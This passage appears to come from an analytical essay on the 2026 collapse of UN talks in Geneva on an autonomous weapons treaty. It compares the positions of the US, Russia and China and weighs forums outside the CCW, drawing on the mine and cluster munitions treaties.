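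American and Russian diplomats both opposed committing to a treaty, but they behaved differently. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a blog's summary of a Guardian report, diplomats accused Russia of deliberate delay but said the Americans were looking for wording that everyone could accept. The Americans had suggested taking five years to work out a mandate. They also pointed out that Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week.

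The same summary lists China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to have one. China's position was more cooperative than Russia's and may be sincere. But China risked little by taking it while Russia was blocking the talks, much as it risks little by supporting biological weapons inspections while Washington refuses them. Nobody learned whether China would have given up its five conditions.

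Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are fair. The experts have been told to write an instrument for the first time, but any member can still block it.

### Whether another forum would do better

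The choice of forum has mattered more than the wording. Despite Russian and American objections, 163 countries passed a resolution in October calling for negotiations. Three weeks later, in a forum that works by consensus, a large majority could not keep the word "negotiate" in the text. China has also been more willing to accept texts on military AI at the UN than at summits organised by American allies. A better term than "responsible" might have made Russia slightly more receptive, but it also refused a mandate that didn't use "responsible".

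The forum has less effect on what the three powers will accept as binding. Russia opposes the resolutions in the General Assembly, where it has no veto, and used its veto in the CCW to block the mandate. The United States has turned against both the UN resolutions and the voluntary summit texts. Countries that want to discuss military AI without making commitments have another place to do so, since UN members met in Geneva in 2026 for a general exchange on the subject. Many of them worried that faster decisions in combat would leave less time for human judgement, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*.

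Supporters of a treaty could also negotiate one outside the CCW. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that such negotiations can take as little as 15 months. More than 160 countries joined the mine ban and destroyed tens of millions of mines, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

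That example also supports part of the Russian argument about consent. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the mine ban because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never been bound by it. Four of those five had abstained in a vote on autonomous weapons the year before. They might well stay out of a drone treaty that Russia hadn't joined, or join it and leave when they felt threatened.
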